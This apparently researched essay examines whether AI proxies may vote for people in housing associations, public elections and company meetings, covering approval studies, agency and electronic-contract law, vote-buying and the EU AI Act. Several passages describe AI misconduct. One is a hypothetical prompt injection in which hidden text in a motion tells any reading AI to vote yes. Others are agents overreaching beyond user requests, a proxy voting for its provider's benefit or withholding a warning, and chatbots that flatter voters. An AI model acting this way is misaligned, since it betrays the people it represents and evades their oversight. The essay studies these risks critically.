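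L is even harder to set. If Ana cares only about the result, L is what the result is worth to her multiplied by the chance that her vote decides it. If the result is worth 1,000 minutes to her, L is about 12 minutes in the close contest described earlier, where her vote has about a 1 in 85 chance of being decisive. The proxy should then ask if p is below 0.83. In the lopsided contest, where the chance is 1 in 23 billion, it should never ask. Levine's investor has hundreds of votes a year that hardly matter, so a proxy would very rarely ask about them.

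That may suit each principal but be bad for the group. If a thousand proxies all decide that their own vote is too unlikely to matter, none of them asks, and an error they share can determine the result. Ana's L also leaves out the harm a wrong vote could do to her neighbours, so the association may want her proxy to ask more often than she would like.

Some votes need Ana's confirmation however high p is. If the association votes on selling the building or expelling a member, an accurate prediction of her answer doesn't replace the answer, just as a surgeon who is sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. Votes in which the provider has a stake also need her confirmation, because the provider's own software calculates p. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests for permission show whether an action can be undone. A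 cast vote usually can't be undone, but its effects sometimes can. The association can revise a gardening budget next year, but it can't easily buy back the building.

The rule doesn't cover what the proxy should do if Ana doesn't reply. If she would lose 5 minutes to an unwanted abstention and 20 to a wrong vote, the proxy should vote when p is above 0.75 and abstain when it is lower.

### Do people check what they approve?

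The rule also assumes that Ana gives the right answer when the proxy asks. She may not if the proxy shows her a vote it has already prepared and she only has to approve it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding software approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests, and only 13.6 per cent blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

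Anthropic published these figures to explain why its software would stop asking by default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Still, the result is bad enough to matter for the consulting rule. If r is the share of wrong votes that Ana catches when she is asked for approval, the proxy should ask only when

r × (1 − p) × L > c

With r at 0.136 and L and c unchanged, asking for approval is worth the interruption only when p is below about 0.26, and a proxy with p that low would do better to cast the opposite vote.

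An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, but that result doesn't fully carry over to a second AI checking Ana's votes. A command that deletes a company's database is dangerous whoever runs it, while a yes to the levy is wrong only if Ana opposes it. A second AI could catch a vote that contradicts her instructions, but it would have no better access than the first to an opinion she hasn't expressed.

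Standing instructions may not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent in one of three ways. The agent took 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

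The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than those who considered every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Ana could do much the same by telling her proxy to ask about everything and then accepting whatever it suggests.

The wording of a request may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the request for approval showed a command without making its effect clear. "Approve a no on motion 14?" has the same weakness, and Ana would learn more from "A no leaves the roof unrepaired and saves you $400".

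None of these studies tested votes, and people may take more care over a few decisions about their own home than over the fiftieth command of the day. Anthropic's users did reject 39 per cent of the plans the software proposed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. A proxy could also ask Ana how she wants to vote before showing her its draft, so that she forms her own answer first. With her prior consent, the provider could test how carefully she checks by occasionally showing her a draft that contradicts her stated views, and make sure that this draft is never submitted.

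### People who would otherwise not vote

It is little use for a proxy to ask questions if the person never answers. Schneier and Sanders argue that proxies could make influence more equal, because less affluent people often vote less, and that ballots could cover hundreds of issues if people didn't have to study each one. Low and Duys describe a tenants' committee that decides on a rent increase while most of the people affected are elsewhere. They want agents to represent absent people without replacing anyone who takes part. On this view, a proxy's imperfect vote should be compared with no vote at all. In the simulation by Shah and colleagues, software that voted for absent people kept influence more equal.

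Experiments on delegation between people are less encouraging. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes two by Campbell and colleagues on liquid democracy, which lets people pass their votes to someone they consider better informed. Participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups did worse than when everyone voted. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that delegation also did worse than letting people abstain. It favours AI that helps citizens express their own views over AI that speaks for them. Delegation in these experiments gave some voters extra votes. Personal proxies don't do that, but a thousand proxies running on one model could concentrate influence in a similar way.

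Even if proxies improved the results, being able to predict a member's preference would not give a proxy the authority to vote for them. Some members stay away on purpose, perhaps because they don't feel entitled to decide a question that hardly affects them. A provider that automatically enrolled every absent member would override that choice, however accurate its predictions.

A member who says "vote as you think I would on everything except selling the building, until next year's meeting" has given a very wide mandate. The case for letting a proxy decide without asking is strongest here, because the member has chosen the arrangement and it expires unless they renew it. Renewal matters because people change their minds and rarely come back to correct their software. Low and Duys warn that an agent whose user never returns ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

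## Does the law treat an AI's vote as the person's own act?

A member who tells her proxy to use its own judgment has agreed to the arrangement, but the association still has to know whether the vote is legally hers. Lawyers can connect the software's output to the person in two ways. They can treat the software as a tool, so that whatever it produces is the act of the person using it. Or they can borrow from agency law and ask whether the person authorised this particular vote. The two approaches give different results mainly when the software does something its user never wanted.

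Legislators wrote the rules on tools with contracts in mind, and courts developed agency law for people. No published ruling appears to address a vote chosen by an AI, though a dispute in a small association could easily go unreported. The rules are fairly settled, but how they apply to Ana's vote is an inference.

### Software as a tool

In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute for the American states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. The Act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". The term is misleading, because the official comments describe such a program as a tool with "no independent volition of its own". Under those comments, whoever uses the tool is generally responsible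 for the results.

Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", and any kind of evidence can prove this, including evidence about passwords. According to the comments, what a person's software does counts as the person's own act. In their example, a computer orders goods when it receives certain stock figures, and the order is its owner's, just as if an employee had typed it. However, section 9 only applies existing law to electronic records. The legal effect of an attributed record depends on the circumstances and on other law.

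Under section 14, two programs can make a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. The commissioners answer the objection that nobody meant to agree by reasoning that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

Section 10 lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct them. The person must report the error promptly, give back anything received and not have benefited from it. The rule does not cover errors made by the person's own program. If it applied to votes, it might help Ana when she ticks the wrong box on the association's website, but not when her own proxy ticks it for her.

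UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 and published it with a guide in 2025. The model law has force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute what a system does. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. An action can be attributed to a user who didn't know about each step or expect the outcome.

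By these tests, both Ana and her provider have some connection to her vote. The provider controls many of the settings, but Ana's connection is probably stronger because she started the proxy and it used her right to vote. That would be harder to argue if the provider had switched on automatic voting without telling her.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A purchasing program's order for 100 new roofs for a single building would probably meet both conditions.

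The commissioners foresaw in 1999 that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to adjust. UNCITRAL's drafters had modern AI in view and still treated it as a tool. They kept the word "decision" out of Article 5, which recognises contracts made by software, because, according to the guide, it might suggest that the software has a will of its own. Courts also seem inclined to treat AI as a tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian ruling that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

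### Agency law by analogy

Agency law starts from what the principal authorised. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. Some of this authority is implied, so a person hired to sell a car may normally show it to buyers without asking the owner first.

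Apparent authority depends on what an outsider believes. If Ana tells the association's secretary that her son votes for her, his vote can bind her even if she has privately told him not to vote. The secretary's belief must be reasonable and based on something Ana said or did, not just on her son's claim to represent her.

Ratification is approval given after the act. If Ana's son votes without authority and she then accepts the vote, the law generally treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. She must know the important facts, and she can't accept only the parts she likes. It may also be too late for her to ratify if circumstances have changed and doing so would be unfair to others.

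Software fits these rules badly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so a court would need a substitute, such as what a sensible person would have understood from Ana's instructions. The *Restatement* says that programs are not agents but "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that the *Restatement* qualifies its position with "at present" and relies on a single article. Some scholars disagree with the position because agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to disobey.

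The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that when a human agent exceeds both actual and apparent authority, the law can hold the agent liable instead of the principal. If software exceeds its authority in the same way, there is no one to hold liable. A vote cast this way could be counted even though it is legally no one's act.

The company behind the software could be the legal agent instead, depending on how its service works. *Agents Aren't Agents* distinguishes a program that updates a user's blog under the user's own name, which creates no agency relationship, from a literary agency that uses AI to pitch its clients' books. An app that logs into Ana's account and fills in her ballot is more like the blog program, while a company that tells the association that it represents Ana is more like the literary agency. In *Mobley v Workday*, another case that Blycha and colleagues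 cite, an American court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening had acted as an employer's agent.

The software can't be the company's subagent either, according to *Agents Aren't Agents*. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the company's. Software can do neither, because it has nothing to lose and follows its developer's instructions first.

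### Useful questions, misleading promises

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems that arise whenever someone acts for someone else, but doesn't argue that courts should apply it directly to AI. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has unclear authority, may serve other interests and may pass the work on. A human agent, for instance, must tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know. A proxy that read a surveyor's warning about the roof and told Ana only "I voted no" would fall short of that standard. The standard is hard to enforce, though, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies would work, since software may not respond to rewards or penalties and can act too fast for people to monitor.

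Desai and Riedl take a similar view and treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. In their other paper, Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the attempt to make AI do what people want when their instructions are incomplete. They find that computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to outsiders who deal with the software. Both matter in voting because the provider may have a stake in the result and every other member is an outsider.

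*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that users may take the word "agent" literally and assume that the software owes them loyalty. The software has no duties to them, and the company behind it can use its terms of service to narrow whatever duties the company has. For some human agents, the law sets duties that no contract can remove. California, for example, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers. Most fields in which AI agents work have no such rules. If Ana's provider advertises "a delegate who is always on your side", she should check whether the contract includes that promise.

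This warning doesn't undermine Kolt's use of agency law. It still makes sense to ask a provider whether its proxy is loyal, even if the law doesn't yet guarantee that loyalty.

### Is a vote like a contract?

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* applies only to a "transaction", which it defines as actions between two or more persons relating to "business, commercial, or governmental affairs". Ana's vote on a repair levy arguably qualifies, since she sends it to the association and the levy is the association's business. But the Act's comments exclude "unilateral or non-transactional actions", such as signing a will. Ana's vote partly resembles these, because she needs nobody's agreement to cast it and receives nothing in return.

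The closest ruling is probably *Anderson v. Bell*, which Utah's Supreme Court decided in 2010. An independent candidate for governor needed 1,000 signatures and had collected some of them electronically. The lieutenant governor struck those out, which left the candidate short. The court rejected the lieutenant governor's argument that the signatures were not part of a transaction. It read the Act's list of exceptions narrowly, as InfoLawGroup's *Electronic Signatures Come of Age* (2010) explains. *Digital Democracy*, a law review note on the case, reports that Utah's legislature then changed the election code to exclude electronic signatures.

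The court's reasoning might still help a member of a private association in Utah argue that votes fall under the Act. But the candidate's supporters had decided for themselves to sign, so the case doesn't settle what happens when software makes the choice.

Even if a vote is a transaction, section 14, which excuses the lack of human review, may not apply to it. The Act defines an "automated transaction" as one in which nobody reviews the steps in forming a contract, performing one or fulfilling an obligation. Voting is not obviously any of these. So the rule on attribution could cover Ana's vote even if section 14 does not.

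UNCITRAL's model law covers only contracts, but it might apply to votes in an association. Courts in many places treat an association's rules as a contract among its members, and UNCITRAL's guide extends the law to "the exercise of rights under the contract", which could include voting. But the guide's examples are an insurer rejecting a claim and a buyer naming a place of delivery, so a court might well find this reading too broad.

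Neither text would necessarily override a rule that members must vote in person. The guide accepts that a contract may require human involvement, and a California court read such a requirement strictly in *Ni v. Slocum*, described in *Cal Ct App No iSign for You* (2011). A voter had used his smartphone to sign a petition for a ballot measure on legalising marijuana. The court held that he had not "personally affixed" his signature as state law required. He had at least made the choice himself, and Ana could not say that of a vote her proxy chose.

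### Who relies on the vote, and can Ana take it back?

A seller who ships goods relies on the buyer's order, which is a good reason to hold the buyer to it even if a program sent it. Hardly anyone relies on Ana's vote alone. The secretary relies on the total and the roofers on the result, and in the original count of 521 to 479, striking out her vote would not harm any of them. Because people rely on the count and its result rather than on her vote, the case for holding her to a vote she didn't want is weaker, but the case for leaving the result alone is stronger. However, if Ana's proxy promised her vote to a neighbour in return for his, the neighbour relied on that particular vote, and the deal looks much more like an ordinary contract.

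Neither the Act nor the model law has a rule for withdrawing a vote after the count. A buyer can often undo a mistaken order by returning the goods, but Ana has nothing to return, and her ballot may be secret. Many associations let members change an open vote until the chair announces the result. A right to change a vote after that would let people vote again once they knew the outcome.

Late ratification raises the same difficulty. Suppose the levy passes by 500 to 499, and Ana's proxy cast one of the yes votes, contrary to her instructions. Without that vote, the levy fails on a tie. If Ana could ratify the vote after the announcement, she alone would decide, knowing the result, whether the other members had to pay. The *Restatement* doesn't allow ratification after a deadline that fixes other people's rights. Ana could therefore probably ratify the vote while the ballot was open, but not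 after it had closed with her vote deciding the result.

Providers have their own reasons to encourage ratification. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that a company could make users approve its software's actions afterwards, so that a harmful outcome looks like the user's own decision. Ana has some protection because she must know the important facts for her ratification to count. If she taps "approve all" on a monthly summary that lists forty votes by number, she has a good argument that she never knew the AI had voted yes to the levy.

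### Three versions of Ana's vote

Suppose a court did apply these rules to votes. The yes from Ana's proxy could have come about in several ways, with different results.

| What happened | If the proxy is a tool | If agency law applies by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| It misread a clear instruction | Probably her vote | Not her vote, unless she had vouched for the proxy or ratifies the vote |
| It used discretion she had given it | Her vote | Her vote |
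| A stranger took control of it | Not her vote, if the evidence shows this | Not her vote, unless her own conduct misled the association |

In the first version, Ana tells her proxy to oppose the levy. The motion is "to reject the proposal to postpone the levy", and the proxy misreads the double negative and votes yes. If the proxy is a tool, this is an error by her own software. Section 10 might help her if she and the association had agreed on a check that would have caught the error, such as a receipt for her to confirm, and the association had skipped it. Otherwise she would depend on the general law of mistake, which gives little help when only one side was mistaken, unless the other side had reason to know. UNCITRAL's optional Article 8 would produce much the same result. The secretary has no reason to suspect a mistake, because about half the members are voting yes.

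A human agent with the same instruction would have had no actual authority to vote yes. Whether the vote bound Ana would then depend on what she had told the association. If she had registered the proxy with the secretary, he could reasonably assume it had authority, and her private instruction would not matter. If the vote simply arrived from her account, he would assume she had cast it herself. Apparent authority doesn't fit here because he would have no belief about an agent's authority, and a court would probably go back to treating the software as a tool. Being open about her proxy could therefore make it harder for Ana to disown its votes under agency law.

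In the second version, Ana tells the proxy to use its judgment to keep her housing costs down. It votes yes because a leaking roof would cost her more than the levy. This is her vote on either approach, since a yes is a reasonable reading of her instruction, and a poor decision can still be authorised. Her instruction does not authorise every use of that discretion, however. As the legal scholar Tamar Frankel observed, in a passage Kolt quotes, people with delegated power are able to use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. If the proxy voted yes because its provider had a deal with the roofers, Ana could argue under agency law that the vote was outside her mandate, but she would not have that argument if the law treated the software as a tool.

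In the third version, a stranger steals Ana's password and orders her proxy to vote yes. Under Section 9, the question is whether the vote was her act, and the comments allow evidence of forgery to show that it wasn't. The association could answer with its login records, but these would not settle the matter. Blycha and colleagues argue that technical protocols can show that a program had permission to act but not who had the legal authority to give that permission. Under agency law, the stranger has no actual authority, and has apparent authority only if Ana did something to suggest it. If she carelessly left her account open to others, the association might argue that she can't deny the vote.

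Someone else can also take control of the AI without a password. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions hidden instructions in web pages and documents as one cause of errors. A neighbour might add invisible text to the motion, telling any AI that reads it to vote yes. Ana's own software would then cast the vote from her account, much as if it had misread the motion, so the vote would probably be hers if the software is a tool. Article 8 might still release her, because it covers interference by outsiders, but only if the association should have known that she didn't expect the vote. She could reasonably argue that it should have known if the hidden text was in a document the association itself had sent out.

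## May an AI vote for a citizen in a public election?

No country appears to let software choose and cast a citizen's vote in a public election. To allow it, a country would have to change its election law, and in some cases its constitution, whereas Ana's housing association could decide to accept votes from AI proxies at its next meeting. Several countries do let one citizen vote for another, so the case against software can't simply be that people must always vote for themselves.

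### Personal, equal, free and secret

Article 48 of Italy's constitution requires the vote to be "personal and equal, free and secret". A vote is personal if the citizen casts it without handing the choice to anyone else, and equal if it counts as much as every other vote. It is free if nobody forces or bribes the voter, and secret if nobody else can find out how the citizen voted. Secrecy mostly protects the voter's freedom, since an employer who can't see a worker's ballot can't punish the worker for it.

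Under Italy's election law of 1957, voting is personal and no one may represent a voter. A voter who is blind, paralysed or similarly impaired may bring a companion into the booth, but the companion must be a registered voter and may help only one person. Software can't register to vote, so it can't be the companion. Voters also can't use a chatbot on their phones in the booth, because since 2008 Italian law has banned from it any device that can take photographs.

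An Italian can still ask a chatbot for advice at home, note down the answer and copy it onto the ballot. Article 48 concerns who votes, and no law could easily control how people make up their minds.

### Countries that allow human proxies

France's constitution requires elections to be universal, equal and secret, but doesn't require citizens to vote personally. Any French voter may appoint another voter as a proxy without giving a reason. Britain and the Netherlands allow proxies too, and all three countries limit how many people one proxy may vote for.

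| Country | Who may be a proxy | Limit for each proxy |
|---|---|---|
| France | Anyone with the right to vote | Two voters, only one of whom may have made the appointment in France |
| United Kingdom (parliamentary elections) | Anyone old enough to vote and not legally barred from it | Four voters, of whom at least two must be overseas or service voters if the proxy acts for all four |
| Netherlands | Anyone entitled to vote in that election | Two voters, whose votes the proxy must cast together with their own |

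Software fails all three tests because it isn't a person who could vote. A parliament could drop that requirement, but it would then have to decide how the limits apply to AI proxies. If each copy of an AI counts as a separate proxy, each serves one voter and no provider reaches the limit. If the provider counts as the proxy, it exceeds the French limit once it has three customers. Counting by provider better fits the purpose of the limits, which is to stop anyone from collecting many other people's votes, because a provider can change how all its copies vote with one update.

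Dutch law also makes it an offence to approach people systematically to get them to sign proxy forms. An app that asked each of its users whether it should vote on their behalf would be doing much the same thing.

Researchers measure how faithfully AI proxies follow voters' wishes, but nobody in these countries measures this for human proxies. The ballot is secret, so a Frenchwoman who appoints her brother can't check that he voted as she asked, and he could let a chatbot decide. Rejecting AI proxies only because they sometimes get a vote wrong would therefore be inconsistent. However, a dishonest brother can misuse at most two votes besides his own, and his sister chose him because she knows him. She can also cancel the appointment, or vote herself if she reaches the polling station before he does. Unless she lives abroad, the appointment lasts a year at most.

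### Advice, marking and casting

Americans can't appoint a proxy in public elections, but some can have help in the booth. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act lets voters who need assistance because they are blind, disabled or unable to read or write choose any person to help them, except their employer, an officer of their union, or an agent of the employer or union. Software isn't a "person", so the section doesn't give voters a right to bring a chatbot into the booth. The exceptions are still a useful guide for AI, because a voting assistant supplied by an employer would raise the same concern about pressure on the voter.

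Software already marks American ballots, but the voter makes all the choices. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires accessible voting equipment, such as machines that read out the candidates' names and print the voter's choices. It also requires voting systems to let voters check their choices before casting their ballots.

An AI might advise a voter, mark a ballot that the voter then checks, or cast the ballot itself. Advice leaves the choice with the voter and, outside the voting booth, is legal almost everywhere.

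Marking the ballot is harder to classify. Many American states let disabled or overseas voters fill in a ballot on their own computer and print it, and an AI could fill it in for them. If the voter reads the completed ballot, changes what she dislikes, signs the envelope and posts it, her vote seems about as personal as one copied from a party leaflet. Some states might still treat the software as unlawful assistance, especially if she has to declare that she marked the ballot herself.

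This argument depends on the voter checking the ballot. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2020 by having 241 people vote in a mock polling place, on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot. Among those who received no extra prompting, only 40 per cent looked over the printout, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. These participants at least knew whom they had chosen, whereas a voter whose AI also picked the candidates has no choice of her own to compare with the ballot.

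If an AI casts the vote, the citizen loses even the chance to check the choice first. In their AI Frontiers essay, Schneier and Sanders call authorising an AI to vote "far more" speculative than asking it for advice, and none of the rules above would allow it.

### CivicU goes to court

A state might pass a law allowing an AI to vote for a citizen. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, an article for The Fulcrum, Frazier imagines that an American "State Y" introduces a system called VoteGPT. The system uses a person's social media profiles, tax returns and streaming accounts to build a clone of them, called a "CivicU". Anyone can choose to have their CivicU fill in their ballot. Turnout reaches nearly 90 per cent, with AI casting about a third of all votes, and a losing candidate for the House of Representatives sues.

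State Y argues that the Constitution lets states decide how to run elections, that no federal law bans AI agents from voting, and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. The Constitution does leave the "manner" of congressional elections to the states unless Congress sets its own rules. But the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that this power lets states regulate procedure, not dictate results. A state that runs the software choosing a third of the votes comes uncomfortably close to dictating results, particularly if the software's choices depend on an assessment of which candidates would be good for people.

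The lack of a federal ban helps State Y less than it seems. A federal statute requires votes for the House to be cast by written or printed ballot, or on a voting machine authorised by state law. State Y could call VoteGPT an authorised machine, but a voting machine normally records a choice somebody has already made. The colonial history is ambiguous too, since in some New England colonies "proxies" often meant written votes that a man had filled in himself and sent with a neighbour.

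The candidate replies that the Founders could not have foreseen such votes and would not have tolerated them. The lack of foresight proves little, because the Founders didn't foresee voting machines either. The text of the Constitution gives the candidate a better argument, because it requires that "the People of the several States" choose the House. That requirement arguably isn't met if a third of the ballots express predictions about what people would choose.

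VoteGPT's developers answer that a CivicU is the same as its voter, so using one is like looking up how to vote on Google. But a person who searches on Google still has to fill in the ballot. State Y also promotes CivicUs by saying that one may vote "better" than its owner by working out what would improve the owner's life. This conflicts with the claim that the two are the same, because a CivicU that improves on its owner's choices is making different choices.

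The AI's predictions are also unlikely to be accurate enough. Suppose 300,000 people vote in the district and CivicU casts 100,000 of the ballots, about as accurately as Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted Americans' votes for president in 2020. About 15,000 ballots would go to the wrong candidate. Most of these errors would cancel out, but a net 3,100 votes would move from one candidate to the other, enough to overturn a lead of up to 6,200 votes.

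Frazier concludes that the Constitution forbids counting any vote not explicitly cast by a human. A candidate challenging such votes should probably win, though more because of the words "the People" and the state's control of the software than because of the Founders' views on machines. Under Frazier's test, a voter could still have an AI mark her ballot, provided she casts it herself. It is less clear whether the test allows her to press "submit" without reading the ballot.

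A candidate who wins this argument in court might still not get the seat, because the Constitution makes the House the judge of its own members' elections. To subtract the AI votes, a court would also need to know whom each CivicU had voted for, and it could find out only if the software had kept a record that a secret ballot is supposed to prevent.

### A vote that can be proved

Paper ballots make vote-buying unreliable because a voter can take the money, vote as she likes and lie to the buyer. If a buyer pays $20 to each of a hundred people and only a quarter keep their word, each vote he gets costs him $80. If he can demand proof before paying, each vote costs him $20.

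An AI proxy can supply that proof. It has the principal's instructions, the reasons for the vote and often a confirmation that the ballot arrived, and the principal can forward all of it in seconds. Even before the election, a buyer could pay people to give their proxies a standing instruction and send him a screenshot of the settings. The same record would let a domineering husband or an employer check that someone had obeyed.

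Human proxies also know how they voted, but they can usually offer a buyer only their word. Voters can already photograph their ballots as proof, and Italy banned phones from the booth to prevent this. In 2016, a US federal appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban on sharing photographs of marked ballots because the state could not show that such photographs had led to vote-buying. A photograph is weaker evidence than an AI proxy's record of a completed vote, because a voter can photograph one ballot, spoil it and ask for another.

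The AI's provider creates a separate problem, because a company with a million customers would know before the polls closed how all of them had voted. A hacker, a government or a campaign would have good reason to want that information.

Deleting the records would protect secrecy, but then no voter could tell whether her proxy had followed her instructions. In Ana's association, a message saying "I voted yes to the levy" helps her catch a mistake, but in a public election she could use the same message as proof to sell her vote.

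Estonia's rules for online voting in national elections offer a partial answer to vote buying. Citizens can vote online as often as they like while online voting is open, but only the last vote counts, and a paper vote replaces it. A buyer who sees proof of one vote therefore can't be sure that it will count. Under the same rule, a voter could sell the receipt for her AI proxy's vote and then replace that vote herself. But the rule protects only people who vote again, and the appeal of a proxy is that they don't have to vote themselves.

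### What voters do with chatbots

So far, voters have used AI only for advice, and most don't use it even for that. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots to find information about the midterm elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 per cent of these users wanted to know candidates' positions, and 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

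In April, 63 per cent of Americans polled for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. When he asked about immigration, it said it had avoided assuming that a Democratic candidate held her party's usual positions, because she had published little on the subject. Johnson thought ChatGPT was "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select facts that reinforce the way a voter already leans, so that the voter becomes more confident without learning much.

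Chatbots have become better at basic facts about voting. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, found errors in 6.9 per cent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's in late 2025, but none in early 2026. Many of the correct answers were still incomplete or didn't send voters to their state's official website. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The findings may differ because they involved different chatbots or questions.

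Recommending a party is harder for a chatbot than giving the date of an election. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot.

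Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compares this with polls that gave the two parties 20 and 16 per cent. A voting guide should match each user's views rather than the national average, so the comparison isn't quite right. The authority's more damaging evidence was that the chatbots almost never suggested certain smaller parties, even when a user's answers matched one of them exactly. The chatbots also seldom put D66 first, and it went on to win the most votes.

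These chatbots date from 2025, but the German study of Gemini found a similar tilt in a newer model, so better models haven't clearly solved the problem. Younger voters are the most open to such advice. In a University of Amsterdam survey (2025), 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI how to vote, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

### The EU's AI Act

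The Dutch authority wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI. Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists systems "intended to be used" to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. The Act's *Recital 62* explains this entry by citing the danger of outside interference with the right to vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

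The word "intended" leaves it unclear whether the Act's wording covers general chatbots. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as a voting guide, even if people use it as one. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* notes that the group had already found the Act not protective enough. A company that sold an AI proxy specifically for elections would find it much harder to deny that it intended that use.

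Such a company might also argue that its proxy is exempt. The Act exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, and a proxy that votes silently sends its output to the election office, not to the voter. On that reading, the Act would regulate a proxy that advises voters but not one that votes for them. A court would probably reject this argument, because the Act's examples of exempt systems are tools for organising campaigns, while a proxy that casts votes affects the outcome directly.

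Having the voter check the ballot wouldn't exempt the provider either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft dates from 19 May 2026, has no timetable for adoption and won't be binding even when final.

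None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, as the National Law Review explains. France will elect a president before then. Even once the duties apply, meeting the Act's standards won't give a proxy the right to vote, because national election law determines who may cast a ballot.

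### May legislators delegate their own votes?

Legislators usually vote in public, so an AI that kept a record of their votes would not threaten secrecy. The rules on delegation are strict because the voters chose that particular person. France lets any citizen appoint a proxy in an election, but Article 27 of its constitution makes the vote of a member of parliament personal. The law may allow delegation in exceptional cases, but nobody may hold more than one colleague's vote.

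The US House of Representatives allowed proxy voting from May 2020 until the start of 2023 because of the pandemic. A member could vote for up to ten absent colleagues, but had to follow each colleague's exact instructions for each vote. An AI could have followed such instructions, but only another member could serve as a proxy.

A legislator can avoid these rules by asking an AI what to do and then voting in person. In 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as "AI Steve", promising to follow policies that local people would shape through a chatbot. He won 179 votes. If he had been elected, he could lawfully have followed or ignored the chatbot users' wishes when he voted in parliament.

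## May an AI vote for a shareholder or a director?

Under company law, a shareholder may appoint someone else to vote, but a director normally has to vote in person. France makes much the same distinction between its voters and its members of parliament. Software therefore plays a much larger part in shareholders' votes than in directors' votes, although it has not become anyone's legal proxy.

### From the owner to the ballot

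Suppose Ana buys ten shares in a listed American company through an app. The company's register probably doesn't include her name. For most listed American shares, the registered owner is Cede & Co., which holds them for a central depository used by brokers and banks. Before a meeting, Cede passes its voting rights to the brokers. Ana's broker then sends her the company's proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote, and a form for her instructions. She ticks her choices, and a processing firm sends them to the meeting with those of other investors. If she gives no instructions, stock exchange rules may let the broker vote her shares on routine matters, such as confirming the auditor, but not on contested ones.

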